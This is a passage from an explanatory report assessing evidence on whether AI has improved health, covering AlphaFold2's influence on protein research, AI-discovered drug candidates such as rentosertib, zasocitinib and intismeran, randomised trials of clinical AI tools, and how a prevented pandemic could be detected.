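| Drug researchers start to target these proteins | No significant increase in published early-stage drug tests by 2024 | Not so far |
| New drugs make patients healthier | None, since such drugs would take years to arrive | Unknown |

For the second link, one rival explanation is that some other technology or a change in scientific fashion drew attention to the unsolved proteins around 2021. Hill and Stein tested this using citations. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers about solved ones did, which suggests that AlphaFold2 caused at least part of the shift. They also checked whether COVID research could explain the shift, but including the virus's proteins made no noticeable difference.

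The third link may just be slow. Drug researchers usually want to know what a protein does and how it relates to a disease before they test molecules on it, and a predicted structure alone doesn't tell them. Papers about how the unsolved proteins relate to disease had increased sharply by 2024, so researchers may be gaining that knowledge. But the estimate for early drug tests is imprecise, and companies often keep such tests secret, so there may already be more testing than the data show. On present evidence, AlphaFold2 has contributed to basic biology, but any contribution to patients' health is unproven.

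A contribution analysis can show that AI played a part in an outcome without showing how large the part was. It could not establish by itself that AI caused at least half of a fall in cancer deaths. The steps it traces from AI to the outcome can also each happen without one causing the next. For example, biologists might publish more about one group of proteins because of AlphaFold2 while drug companies succeed with a different group for unrelated reasons.

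A promoter can also choose a story whose links are easy to confirm, and any story may miss the route that turns out to matter. For example, AlphaFold2 might help patients mainly through the design of new proteins, which the table above leaves out. Promoters and sceptics should therefore agree in advance on the links, the rival explanations and the evidence that would disprove each link.

The method would be most useful to the cancer panel as a check on other estimates. If a statistical model estimated that AI was preventing 25 cancer deaths per 100,000 people a year, the panel should doubt that estimate unless it could name the treatments or screening tools responsible and show that enough patients received them.

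## Has AI produced a cure, and what would count as one?

AI had not produced a cure by late November 2026, and neither American nor European regulators had approved a drug for which AI found both the target and the molecule. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November, lists no FDA approval even under looser definitions of "AI-discovered". That could soon change, as pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date for a decision on zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists found partly with machine learning.

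### The candidates in trials

The ledger's figure of 117 candidates comes from *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. They counted candidates from 63 companies as "AI-enabled", a broad label that can include molecules that AI didn't design. By 1 December 2025, 60 of the 117 had completed Phase I and 8 had completed Phase II, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey. (The ledger dates the same count to July 2025.) These figures are not success rates, because many trials were still running and a completed trial can have a bad result.

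Other trackers count more than 170 candidates. The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to discover a drug, so each tracker applies its own definition and depends heavily on what companies disclose.

Very few candidates have reached Phase III. Apart from zasocitinib and rentosertib, the most advanced is probably GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate:Biomedicines says it optimised with AI. Its two Phase III trials are each due to enrol 786 people, and AIAIAI.FYI expects the main results in late 2028 or early 2029.

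IntuitionLabs' list of abandoned candidates is nearly as long as its list of advancing ones. In January 2020 DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, became the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. The developer dropped it two years later because it had not met the trial's criteria. Its exploratory research had taken less than a year, compared with the usual four and a half. BenevolentAI used AI to propose the target of BEN-2293, an eczema treatment. In a 28-day trial with 91 adults, the drug was safe but missed its goals for itch and inflammation. Schrödinger stopped work on another drug in August 2025 after it killed two patients.

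Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021 to turn AlphaFold into medicines, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. By 31 July it had not named a drug candidate or treated a patient in a trial. Hassabis, who also runs Isomorphic, expected trials by the end of 2025 and later moved the date to the end of 2026.

### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

LEAP's panellists argued over success rates of 80–90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. These rates come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that AI is good at finding molecules with drug-like properties. PitchBook, an investment data firm, later gave the same rates but drew a much more optimistic conclusion, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

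Newer figures come from IQVIA, which sells data and trial services to drug makers. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies' AI-enabled candidates with other candidates from companies of similar size. This is fairer than comparing them with the whole industry, since small and large companies may take on different kinds of project.

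| Source | Phase I, with AI | Phase I, comparison | Phase II, with AI | Phase II, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues | 80–90% | Substantially lower | About 40% | About the same |
| PitchBook | 80–90% | 40–65% | 40% | 29% |
| IQVIA | 75% | Substantially lower | No figure | About the same |
| FDA's general guide | – | About 70% | – | About 33% |

The 40% success rate in Phase II looks ordinary next to one industry average and good next to another. It also rests on very little data. PitchBook notes that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. If all ten were Phase II trials and four succeeded, that would be weak evidence of an improvement, because drugs with a true success rate of 29% would do at least as well about a third of the time.

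The Phase I advantage is better supported, though AI may not explain all of it. Roland reports that most AI-enabled candidates were molecules designed for targets biologists already knew. Such drugs may be less likely to cause unexpected harm, because earlier drugs have often shown what happens when a molecule blocks the same protein. Roland also warns that IQVIA's sample is small and that industry-wide success rates did not change.

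PitchBook projects that AI could raise the chance that a drug entering Phase I is eventually approved from about 8% to 18%. Its figures give roughly that result if AI-discovered drugs do better than other drugs in Phases I and II and no worse afterwards. But if they do no better in Phase II, as IQVIA found, the chance rises only to about 13%.

### Why Phase II matters most

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a paper led by Andreas Bender, who works on computational drug discovery, called AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". David Shaywitz, one of his co-authors, explains the argument in *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026). They ask why AI is visible everywhere in the drug industry except in the productivity statistics.

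Their model compares equal improvements in speed, cost or the chance of success at different stages of development. Raising the chance of success in clinical trials, especially around Phase II, helps most. A simpler calculation with PitchBook's industry averages shows why. On those averages, 52.5% of drugs pass Phase I, 29% of those pass Phase II, and 53% of the drugs that pass Phase II go on to approval. The table shows what happens if AI prevents a fifth of the failures at one stage.

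| Where AI prevents a fifth of failures | Success rate at that stage | Chance of approval from Phase I | Candidates needed per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 8.1% | 12.4 |
| Phase I | 52.5% → 62% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| Phase II | 29% → 43% | 12.0% | 8.3 |
| Phase III and approval | 53% → 62% | 9.5% | 10.5 |

Phase II matters most here because it has the highest failure rate, but that depends on what counts as an equal improvement. If AI raised the success rate itself by a fifth at any one stage, the chance of approval would be 9.7%. Faster or cheaper discovery would still leave companies testing about twelve candidates for each approval.

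Most of these failures do not seem to be the fault of regulators or investors. deepphenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, which accompanies an essay by Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro, cites an analysis in which 57% of clinical failures were due to inadequate efficacy, 17% to safety and 22% to commercial or funding reasons. The analysis covers drugs in general, not AI-discovered ones specifically. A drug can also lack efficacy because the dose was too low or the trial was badly designed.

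Shaywitz argues that AI does best where researchers have plenty of relevant data, a clear goal and quick, reliable feedback. Predicting protein shapes met these conditions because experimenters had spent decades working out structures that a model could learn from. It is much harder to learn from existing data whether a drug will help a patient. A result from one type of cell at one dose may not hold in a person, or even in another laboratory. More data of the same kind will help little if the laboratory tests that produce it do not predict what happens in patients.

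As a result, much of the work on AI has gone into finding ligands, molecules that bind to a target. A drug must also reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, mostly leave other proteins alone, be acceptably safe and improve the patient's condition. The supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026) makes the same point in a table comparing ligand discovery with drug discovery. Public databases contain more than a million ligands known to have some biological activity, while only thousands of drugs are on the market.

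An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 shows how large this gap can be. Claude worked for 24 to 48 hours at a time, reading papers and using other models to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. An outside laboratory made and tested 1,320 designs. As 辰辰 reports, 354 bound, and Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets with usable measurements. That is a strong result in protein design, but Anthropic described binding as only the first step towards a drug.

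Koller thinks the greater problem is choosing the right target. She compares AI-designed drugs to keys and worries that they are often for the wrong locks. In 2024, about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development involved 37 targets. The number of drugs in development had nearly doubled in a decade, yet companies were adding fewer new targets each year. If AI mainly helps companies make more drugs for familiar targets, it will improve treatment for some diseases but produce few treatments for diseases that nobody understands.

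### Eroom's law

People also expected earlier inventions to make drug research more productive. But in 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 99% over sixty years. They called the pattern Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially.

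The decline continued through the arrival of genetically engineered proteins, genome sequencing and machines that test huge numbers of molecules. Each of these advances led to useful medicines. Scannell, another co-author of the Bender paper, therefore argues that to transform the industry's overall productivity, AI would have to do something they did not.

This history is a reason to doubt that better tools will automatically bring more cures, but the trend is a poor baseline for judging AI. In an essay published by the OECD, Szalay writes that the decline lasted well into the 2010s and that new technologies, particularly CRISPR and better predictions of drug safety, were helping to prevent a crash. If productivity had already begun to recover, AI should not get credit for the whole difference between today's output and the output Eroom's law predicts.

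A healthy total of 79 new active substances reached patients worldwide in 2025. But Roland reports that development took as long as at any point in the past decade, partly because enrolment was slow and the gaps between trials grew. These figures don't isolate AI's effect, but they do show that any time AI saved in the laboratory had not yet made the industry's whole process faster.

### The optimists' reply

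Optimists have good evidence that AI speeds up the work before human trials. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* reports that TD Cowen, an investment bank, surveyed 80 people in the drug industry and found that AI was cutting the cost and time of this stage by as much as 70%. Cheaper discovery lets companies try more ideas, and if the failure rate stays the same, twice as many candidates in trials should eventually produce about twice as many drugs.

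However, the survey's own, much more modest forecast is that the number of new development programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. At a constant success rate, 10% more programmes would lead to roughly 10% more approvals, if companies could pay for the trials and find the patients. This would be worth having, but it wouldn't be enough to cure most diseases within a decade.

A stronger reply is that today's results come from older AI. Chemists identified zasocitinib in 2020, and trials take years, so the record up to 2026 can't show what the latest models can do. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) says regulators also deliberately slow development to protect patients. The delay is a good reason not to give up on AI, but it isn't evidence that newer candidates will work.

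AI might also raise the Phase II success rate if researchers collect better data. The investor Robert Nelsen told Primack and Rychlewski that AI will "fundamentally disrupt the industry" once it has more data on cells and populations. Koller also expects AI to transform health eventually. She wants researchers to measure how human biology responds when they disturb it, and to build models of particular diseases rather than of all biology. Such models could help researchers choose drug targets and find the patients most likely to respond to treatment.

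Better proxies would help too, because they could let trials stop bad drugs sooner. But Shaywitz points out that a company that pays to validate a proxy may also help its competitors, so public funders and disease charities might have to do some of the validation. AI can also help before patient trials begin by identifying drugs that will fail, but a count of cures would not include this benefit.

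### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best example of AI as a discoverer, because AI chose both its target and its molecule. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which, according to PharmaVoice, usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis, even with existing drugs. It blocks TNIK, a protein that helps drive scarring and inflammation in the lungs. One of the trial's lead investigators says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. If that is right and the drug works, the case for crediting AI will be unusually strong.

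The Phase IIa trial randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three doses, so each group had only about 18 people. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. This rose by 98.4 millilitres at the top dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the rise ran from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres, so the true rise could be very small or almost twice the estimate.

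Only 67% of the top-dose group completed the treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group. Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. Stopping early could distort the comparison if those who stayed were doing better than those who left.

Small trials have raised hopes before. The AI company Recursion tested its drug REC-994 on patients with malformed blood vessels in the brain. In the Phase II trial, lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 after disappointing results.

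Rentosertib's Phase III trial compares the drug with a placebo at 47 Chinese centres, and ClinicalTrials.gov lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. Even excellent results might show only that the drug slows the disease or restores some lung function.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib has much stronger clinical evidence but a weaker claim to be an AI discovery. It is a pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease in which an overactive immune system causes scaly patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on some of the signals behind the inflammation. AI did not find this target, since Bristol Myers Squibb already sold a TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib (Sotyktu). Chu, in *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*, calls Sotyktu the first of its class.

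Nimbus Therapeutics discovered zasocitinib, which Takeda is now developing. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use", though the label would be good publicity for Nimbus.

The FDA application is based on Phase III data from nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). In two of the trials, 69–71% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. Takeda announced on 14 September 2026 that the FDA had accepted the application for priority review. The European regulator is also reviewing the drug.

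A trial against deucravacitinib, an older drug, gives better evidence of what zasocitinib adds. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. That difference of about 23 patients in every 100 is a large benefit. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, Stein Gold (2026), the trial's principal investigator, attributes it to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long it suppresses a particular immune signal.

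If the FDA approves zasocitinib, trackers will disagree about whether it counts as the first AI drug. The ledger's count will stay at zero, because AI did not choose the target and the trials do not show a cure. LEAP's forecasting question excludes zasocitinib because it requires AI capabilities from after 2022, and the compound was identified in 2020. Manifold's 2030 market might count it if a document shows that machine learning influenced the molecule's final structure.

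### Intismeran

Moderna and Merck's intismeran is different for every patient. The companies sequence the patient's tumour and healthy tissue to find mutations that occur only in the tumour. Machine learning and other software rank the protein fragments these mutations produce by how likely the immune system is to recognise them. Moderna then encodes up to 34 of these fragments in a strand of mRNA, which prompts the patient's immune system to attack cells that carry them.

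The Phase III trial enrolled 1,137 people with high-risk melanoma, a skin cancer, after surgeons had completely removed their tumours. It tested whether adding intismeran to Keytruda, an existing immune therapy, would keep the cancer from returning. In August 2026 the companies announced that the combination had met its goals for survival without any recurrence and survival without distant spread, but they did not give the size of the effect. They were still following patients to see whether those given the combination lived longer overall.

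AI's contribution to the result is unknown. 辰辰 points out that no group in the trial received a vaccine with fragments that people had chosen by other methods. The trial can therefore show that the whole treatment works, including its machine-learning step, but not how much that step matters. A future trial could give some patients a vaccine based on a simpler ranking rule. This would provide a rare direct measure of an algorithm's effect on cancer, though patients and doctors might object if they believed the simpler rule was worse.

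### Treatment, remission, cure and eradication

Whether these drugs are cures depends on what the word means. A treatment eases a disease or slows it down. Remission means that the signs of disease have decreased or disappeared, perhaps only temporarily. The National Cancer Institute considers a cancer cured only if no trace of it remains and it will never come back. Doctors hesitate to use the word even after years of complete remission, because they can't rule out the cancer returning.

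Eradication means permanently ending a disease everywhere, and it neither requires a cure nor follows from one. Vaccination eradicated smallpox although doctors had no cure for it. Tuberculosis has been curable for decades but still kills more than a million people a year. An AI company could therefore cure a disease without making it a "relic of the past".

Here is how the three drugs compare under four possible definitions of success:

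| Drug | AI chose the target | AI designed the molecule | AI used anywhere | Patient cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown; a small trial found better lung function |
| Zasocitinib | No | Partly, with physics-based simulation | Yes | Not shown; many patients had clear skin after 16 weeks |
| Intismeran | Yes, by ranking each patient's mutations | Partly, by selecting what the mRNA encodes | Yes | Not yet known; the cancer returned less often |

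"AI used anywhere" is too loose a definition to be useful. The FDA has received more than 500 submissions for drugs and biological products with an AI component since 2016, and the AI may only have helped choose a dose. The other definitions measure different things, so journalists who write headlines about "AI drugs" should specify which one they are using. The evidence that AI discovered the drug is strongest for rentosertib, while intismeran is the closest to a possible cure.

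Intismeran also shows why a cure can be hard to recognise. Surgery alone will have cured some of the patients, so nobody can point to a healthy person and know that the vaccine cured them. Statisticians can still estimate a cured share for each group. A common model is

*S*(*t*) = *π* + (1 − *π*) × *S*ᵤ(*t*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the share of patients whose cancer has not returned by time *t*, leaving aside deaths from other causes. The cured share is *π*, and *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the share of uncured patients whose cancer has not yet returned. *S*ᵤ(*t*) falls towards zero over time, so *S*(*t*) flattens out at *π*. Suppose *S*(*t*) levels off at 60% with Keytruda alone and at 75% with intismeran added. The vaccine would then have cured an extra 15 patients in every 100. If the two curves eventually met, the vaccine would only have delayed the cancer's return. An early analysis can't distinguish between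 these cases, even if the trial meets its goal, so the companies will need years of follow-up before they can claim a cure.

### Counting health instead of cures

Measuring results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) would credit treatments that help patients without curing them. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. Researchers multiply the years people live with an illness by a weight for its severity, then add the years lost to early death. The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

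Suppose a drug lets someone with lung fibrosis live two years longer, and the illness has a weight of 0.3. The patient gains two years of life but spends them ill, so the drug prevents

2 − (2 × 0.3) = 1.4 DALYs.

Suppose another drug keeps someone's skin clear for ten years, and severe psoriasis has a weight of 0.1. The drug prevents 10 × 0.1 = 1 DALY. Neither patient is cured, so a count of cures would include neither. The weights are invented, but the example shows how a drug for a common, milder illness could improve health more in total than one for a rare, deadly disease.

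DALY weights depend on people's judgements about how bad different illnesses are, and a DALY total can hide who benefits. DALYs also don't measure AI's contribution. If zasocitinib prevented 100,000 DALYs, someone would still have to subtract what deucravacitinib would have prevented and then estimate machine learning's share of the rest.

Counting disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) would make it easier to see whether AI is helping with the illnesses that do the most harm. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023) notes that the market often steers research towards profitable fields such as cancer and immune disease, while work on many infectious diseases is hard to fund. If AI helped produce several psoriasis drugs, the number of approvals would rise, but those drugs would not reduce the DALYs lost to malaria and tuberculosis.

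## Do AI tools in clinics make patients healthier?

Benefits are easiest to attribute to AI when they come from clinical tools, because researchers can test these tools in randomised trials. Such trials are still fairly rare. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that nearly half of clinical AI studies rely on simulated scenarios instead of data from real patients. Tangermann's *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI* quotes a Nature Medicine editorial as saying that evidence of value to patients, providers or health systems "remains scarce".

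### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports on the largest trial of AI in cancer screening. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

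The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. These cancers are often more aggressive or advanced than those found at screening.

| Result | With AI | Without AI | Could chance explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | Unlikely |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 | Easily |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% | Unlikely |
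| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% | No difference |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI than with standard screening (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76), but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse than standard screening, and it narrowly succeeded. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction would need about 1.2 million women, eleven times as many as took part.

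ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news report based on material from The Lancet, nevertheless presents the 12% as an established reduction. It also reports fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but the numbers are small and Gommers and colleagues give them only as a description.

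The trial's clearest practical benefit was less work for radiologists. AI cut their screen reading by 44% in an earlier analysis, and the final results show that this did not lead to many more missed cancers. The result may not hold everywhere, because the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

The published results do not show whether women lived longer. Sensitivity is a poor substitute for survival data because it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. If AI had found the same 338 cancers at screening but there had still been 93 interval cancers, sensitivity would have been 338 ÷ (338 + 93) = 78.4%. Most of the improvement from 73.8% would therefore have appeared even if AI had prevented no interval cancers.

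A milestone for breast screening should measure deaths from breast cancer among all women invited, with interval cancers as an earlier proxy. Workload should have a separate milestone, such as how long women wait for a result, because less time spent reading mammograms helps patients only if radiologists use the saved time well.

### Why earlier detection need not mean longer life

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed in that group over the following two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have caused symptoms later, and finding them early may have saved lives. But early detection can also lead to extra or earlier diagnoses that don't help anyone.

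Lead time is the gap between when screening finds a cancer and when doctors would otherwise have diagnosed it. Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have harmed the patient, perhaps because it grows very slowly or because she would have died of something else first.

Suppose doctors diagnose 100 people with a cancer. Of these, 40 die of it within five years and the other 60 never die of it. The table shows how three changes would affect the figures.

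| What changes | People diagnosed | Deaths within five years of diagnosis | Five-year survival | Deaths from the cancer in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 40 | 60% | 40 |
| AI finds the cancers earlier, but nobody lives longer | 100 | 20 | 80% | 40 |
| AI finds them earlier and also finds 50 harmless cancers | 150 | 20 | 87% | 40 |
| AI changes nothing, but a better drug saves 10 people | 100 | 30 | 70% | 30 |

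In the second row, 20 of the people who die live more than five years after diagnosis, but only because they were diagnosed sooner. In the third, the harmless cancers raise the survival rate further, although 50 people may have had surgery or other treatment they didn't need. Five-year survival improves least with the drug, even though it is the only change that saves anyone.

Researchers can avoid both errors by comparing deaths among everyone they randomised, not survival among those diagnosed. Later screening rounds in Sweden could also help explain the 65 additional cancers. If both groups were screened the same way in those rounds and AI had only found cancers sooner, the group first screened without AI should catch up. A lasting gap would suggest overdiagnosis.

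### Does AI in primary care help patients?

Yesil (2026) writes in *Primary Care AI Fails to Improve Patient Outcomes* that algorithms are "spotting conditions faster" in primary care without making patients healthier. This claim is based on a systematic review by Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*. They searched for studies published from 2011 to 2025 in which clinicians used AI with real patients, and found ten, six of them randomised trials.

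The review does not show that AI found conditions faster. In one trial, software that analysed heart recordings raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. In another, software that searched medical records for signs of dementia increased diagnoses only when clinics combined it with a patient questionnaire. The review's main evidence about speed comes from 28 clinicians, who estimated that AI cut the time they took to review a child's asthma records from 11.3 minutes to 3.5.

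Only two of the trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither found a benefit. In a trial with 184 children, 12% had asthma attacks with AI support and 15% without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The other trial tested a tool that used similar past cases to support physiotherapists in treating pain. Fewer patients had an important improvement in function with the tool (60%) than without it (70%), but the physiotherapists mostly used it to reinforce what they already did. Two trials of such different tools are weak evidence about medical AI in general.

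A trial in Kenya is a better test of recent AI. In 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a large language model checked clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. An earlier study of the tool at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether such a system helped patients. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma and often provide care where doctors are scarce. Randomising patients would have been less reliable, because an officer could use what she learned from the AI with one patient to treat the next.

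The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with AI more highly, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI and 2.0% of patients whose officers didn't. However, the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the group without AI and 90 in the group with it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the odds of treatment failure by 23%, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

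The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but leaves room for a small one that would be worth having. The best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and running the model cost about $0.04 per patient. If that estimate is right, preventing one failure would cost

(1,000 × $0.04) ÷ 5 = $8,

not counting staff time or the cost of the computer system. Detecting modest effects on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

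The benefit might also have been larger if clinicians had responded better to the warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged about 92% of the AI's advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases, and the experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 72%.

In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri says the tool helped her catch a baby's heart defect and that she would otherwise have sent the child home. Her account can be true even though the trial found no clear benefit, because a few such cases would barely change the average for thousands of patients. But stories like hers cannot show how often AI helps, since nobody can report the mistakes that went unnoticed.

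### Trials that did improve outcomes

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from hospitals. In *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues (2026) randomised 77 Chinese hospitals, which treated 21,603 people for strokes caused by blocked blood vessels. Patients at hospitals with the AI-based system had fewer new vascular events, such as further strokes, over the next three months.

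The system covered both hospital care and the prevention of further strokes, so the trial measured the effect of the whole package, not of any one algorithm. BMJ Group reports that Zhang and colleagues see particular promise for regions with few resources. That is plausible, but the system was built into the hospitals' existing computer systems, which a poor rural clinic may not have.

An older trial, from 2024, found a reduction in deaths. Software read heart recordings from 15,965 hospital patients and warned doctors about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. That is about one death avoided for every 140 patients. The reduction was mainly among patients the software had classed as high-risk, as you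 would expect if the warnings were the cause.

*Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care* describes a trial with 19,785 hospital patients in which AI warned staff about the risk of blood clots. Clots fell by 46%, but they were already rare, so the absolute reduction was 0.23 percentage points, or about one clot avoided for every 430 patients. The overall share of patients given preventive treatment did not rise, though the use of mechanical devices to prevent clots did, so it is less clear how the warnings produced the benefit.

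All three tools were used on patients in hospital, with staff nearby who could act on a warning. This may be one reason these tools did better than the ones in primary care, where most patients recover anyway and a clinician may never see them again. But the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

More trials are starting to measure outcomes of this kind. The protocol for *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* makes the number of cardiac arrests the main outcome. The protocol also calls for recording what staff do after an alert, which should help explain the result whether or not the system works.

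### Why the number of authorised devices is a poor measure

The FDA's list of authorised AI devices grew by about 11% in a year, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). This growth shows that companies are bringing more products to market, but not that patients are healthier.

FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% of the devices on the list in mid-2025 had reached the market through 510(k), a process in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The company does not usually have to run a trial showing that patients benefit.

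Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had listed by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and three of those trials had a main outcome such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

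The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the search could miss unregistered studies and trials that the FDA's documents did not mention. Abulibdeh and colleagues also did not compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, so the lack of evidence may be a problem with medical devices generally. But even if the search missed nine out of every ten outcome trials, the great majority of AI devices would still have none.

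Widespread use doesn't prove that a tool helps patients either. More than half of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which was meant to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

The list also leaves out much of the AI that doctors use. By September 2026 it included no device identified as using generative AI. Yet Topol reports in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* that, in a March 2026 survey of 1,700 American doctors, 72% used generative AI for at least one purpose and 35% used it in direct patient care. If a generative AI tool saved many lives, the number of authorised devices might not change.

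A better count would include only tools that randomised trials have shown to improve survival or another outcome patients care about, preferably with a second trial elsewhere confirming the result. It should also record how many patients each tool is used for, since a tool that prevents one death for every 140 patients does little good if only one hospital uses it.

Large public programmes could produce much of this evidence. England's National Health Service plans to invest £10 billion over three years in a programme that includes AI tools for directing patients to care and taking notes. BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence* contrasts such spending with the established system for assessing new medicines. The health service could test these tools by introducing them region by region in random order.

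## How could anyone tell that AI had prevented a pandemic?

Researchers can test a hospital tool by comparing deaths with and without it, but they can't count the deaths that a prevented pandemic would have caused. ISGlobal, a health research institute in Barcelona, describes a 2012 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The virus infected 59 people and killed 34, and the outbreak ended within four months. ISGlobal credits surveillance funded by foreign aid, and calls the result an "invisible win" because the outbreak ended before it could make international news.

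The same virus returned to the country in 2026. By the end of November it had killed more than 6,000 people, according to Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026). The contrast suggests that surveillance helped contain the 2012 outbreak but doesn't prove it, since that outbreak might have died out without it. Anyone who says that AI has prevented a pandemic will face the same problem, and must also separate AI's contribution from that of nurses, laboratories and vaccines.

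### How little quiet years show

One approach is to wait and see whether pandemics become rarer. Suppose they arrive at random, once every 30 years on average. The chance of having none in *t* years is then

*P*(none in *t* years) = *e*^(−*t*/30), where *e* ≈ 2.718.

If AI halved the rate, the 30 would become 60.

| Years without a pandemic | Chance if the rate is unchanged | Chance if the rate has halved |
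|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 85% |
| 20 | 51% | 72% |
| 30 | 37% | 61% |
| 60 | 14% | 37% |
| 90 | 5% | 22% |

Twenty quiet years would therefore be slightly more likely than not even if AI had achieved nothing. It would take about 90 quiet years for that chance to fall to 5%, a common standard for ruling out luck.

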